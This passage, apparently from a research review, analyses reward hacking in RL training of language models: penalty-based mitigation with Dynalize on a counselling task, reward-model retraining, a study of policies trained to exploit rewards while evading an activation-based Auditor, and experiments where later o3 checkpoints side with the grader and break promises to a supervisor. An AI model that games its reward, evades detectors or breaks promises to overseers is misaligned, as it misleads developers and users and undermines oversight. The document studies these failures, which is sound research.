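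Most of the exploits therefore seem to have grown in parallel. But the averages for counselling could hide a few behaviours that earlier penalties encouraged, especially among the rare ones found late. The comparison also covers only behaviours that GLM 5.2 detected and penalized. If the penalties had made the policy more confident, for example, and GLM 5.2 had not penalized that, the test would have missed it.

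### What would settle it

To separate exploits caused by a penalty from those it merely uncovered, a researcher could compare each behaviour's rate just before its own penalty took effect with its rate at the same step in the run without penalties. A higher rate in the penalized run would suggest that earlier penalties had encouraged the behaviour. Baldo and colleagues describe this comparison only for "Okay".

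A cleaner test would be to copy the policy each time a new penalty is ready, then continue training one copy with the new penalty and the other without it, repeating this with several random seeds. If the researcher also measured features not on the list, the difference between the copies would show the off-target drift caused by that penalty.

A cheaper estimate needs no extra training. Because the reward is a sum, the covariance rule divides the pressure on any behaviour $s$ into a part from the reward model and a part from each penalty:

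$$\mathrm{Cov}(s, r_t) = \mathrm{Cov}(s, r_{\text{RM}}) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} \mathrm{Cov}(s, h_j).$$

Suppose half of the replies to a prompt ask several questions at once. "Okay" opens 10% of these replies and 30% of the others, so the two behaviours have a covariance of −0.05. A penalty on asking several questions then adds 0.025 to the upward pressure on "Okay". If the reward model contributes 0.1, the penalty accounts for a fifth of the total. If the two behaviours were independent, the penalty would add nothing.

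Training may not follow these pressures exactly. The researcher can use the Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues tested, to estimate how much each update actually changed a behaviour. Adding up these estimates shows when training favoured the behaviour. The researcher could then see whether the pressure increased after a particular penalty took effect.

Many pairs of the habits penalized on the counselling list are probably positively correlated, since longer replies have room for more of them. Penalizing one habit would then tend to reduce the others, as happened with positively correlated features in the Gaussian model.

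### Whole conversations

Training a policy on single replies does little to discourage it from repeating itself. Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained on conversations containing up to four of the policy's own replies, with another language model playing the patient. The reward model scored each reply given the earlier ones, so it could penalize a fourth "Okay" in a row.

This did not stop the exploitation. MindEval ratings stayed high with Dynalize, but without penalties they rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. GLM 5.2 wrote 13 penalties in this run, some for familiar habits such as stacked questions and offering patients a choice of interpretations.

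A conversation's reward is the average score of its replies, minus any penalties, and each penalty is subtracted only once, however many replies trigger it. Suppose a trick adds one point to a reply's score and carries a penalty of 0.5. Using it in one of four replies raises the average by 0.25, so the reward falls by 0.25 after the penalty. Using it in all four raises the average by 1, so the reward rises by 0.5. The rule therefore deters occasional use more than constant use, even though an opener like "Okay" is a problem because it is repeated constantly.

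### A reward model retrained on its own exploits

Dynalize also produces a list of exploits and many examples of them, which a developer would need to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the counselling replies and added them to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the rejected one triggered at least one. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test data, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%.

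A policy trained on the new reward model alone still improved at first, then got worse while its reward-model score rose. Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other ways to exploit a reward model after developers correct specific biases. A Dynalize run with the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the original 20.

However, about half of the new penalties closely match old ones, including those for stacked questions, long restatements of what the patient said, and explanations of clinical reasoning. Retraining evidently did not remove all of the old exploits, so the new decline is only partly evidence that the policy found new ones.

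The way they chose the new pairs may also have preserved other biases. Each preferred reply had to score above the 75th percentile on the old reward model. If that model rewarded some feature not on the list, the preferred replies would tend to have it, and the retrained model would reward it too.

One new penalty may have resulted from the fix. It targets replies that end a conversation with a curt word or phrase, such as "Night." Many of the original penalties concerned long-windedness, so the preferred replies in the new pairs were probably shorter, and the retrained reward model may have learned to favour brevity. But Baldo and colleagues do not report the lengths of the replies in the new pairs. The only earlier penalty in the new run targeted lengthy explanations, so it could also have encouraged shorter replies.

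### Exploits that rise and fall together

Without penalties, learning one exploit can strengthen another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit a fixed reward model while evading an "Auditor", a small network used to detect exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They trained the policy on one of three kinds of task at a time, then tested it on all three without further training. The table gives the percentage of exploitative responses.

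| Trained to exploit | Sycophancy | Length | Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| Sycophancy | 72.4 | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| Length | 41.8 | 52.3 | 22.6 |
| Code tests | 58.7 | 31.4 | 61.3 |

Training on sycophancy more than quadrupled the exploitation of length. Training on length had a much smaller effect on sycophancy, which rose by 5.6 points. All the other off-target rates also rose. A developer who suppressed sycophancy and then noticed long answers might blame the fix for them, when training on sycophancy had already encouraged both behaviors.

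Some of the rise could come from general damage to the policy rather than a shared exploit. For instance, a policy that has become less capable may abandon correct answers more easily without having learned that agreement earns reward.

The defence also worked against an exploit it was not trained on. Beigi and colleagues took an Auditor trained only on sycophantic responses and used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers in a summarization task. Average length fell from 347 tokens to 178, close to the 162 reached with an Auditor trained on length. An Auditor trained only on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. Suppressing one exploit also suppressed the other, probably because sycophantic and overlong responses looked very similar in the reward model's activations. A penalty on the number of tokens acts on the text instead, so it may not have the same effect.

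The relationship between length and sycophancy also varies between settings, and in the Reddit data described earlier it ran the other way.

### Learning to please the grader

Different exploits could also increase together because the policy has learned to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A new penalty might change only such a model's belief about what is rewarded and leave its general strategy intact.

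To test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader, researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on made-up documents with opposite claims. For example, one copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy learns the reverse. If each copy follows the preference it learned for the grader, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

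Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When two of these other authorities conflicted in the documents, the model's preferences changed much less during training.

The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

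Learning to exploit rewards in training also made models more responsive to their grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for a version that had learned to exploit its rewards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

The increase during o3's training was uneven, with mixed evidence on two of the four main evaluations. These results also come from coding tasks, so they don't show that policies trained on preference reward models become reward-seeking in the same way. A policy can pick up an exploit without any idea of a grader. For example, replies that open with "Okay" can become common just because they score slightly better than the alternatives.
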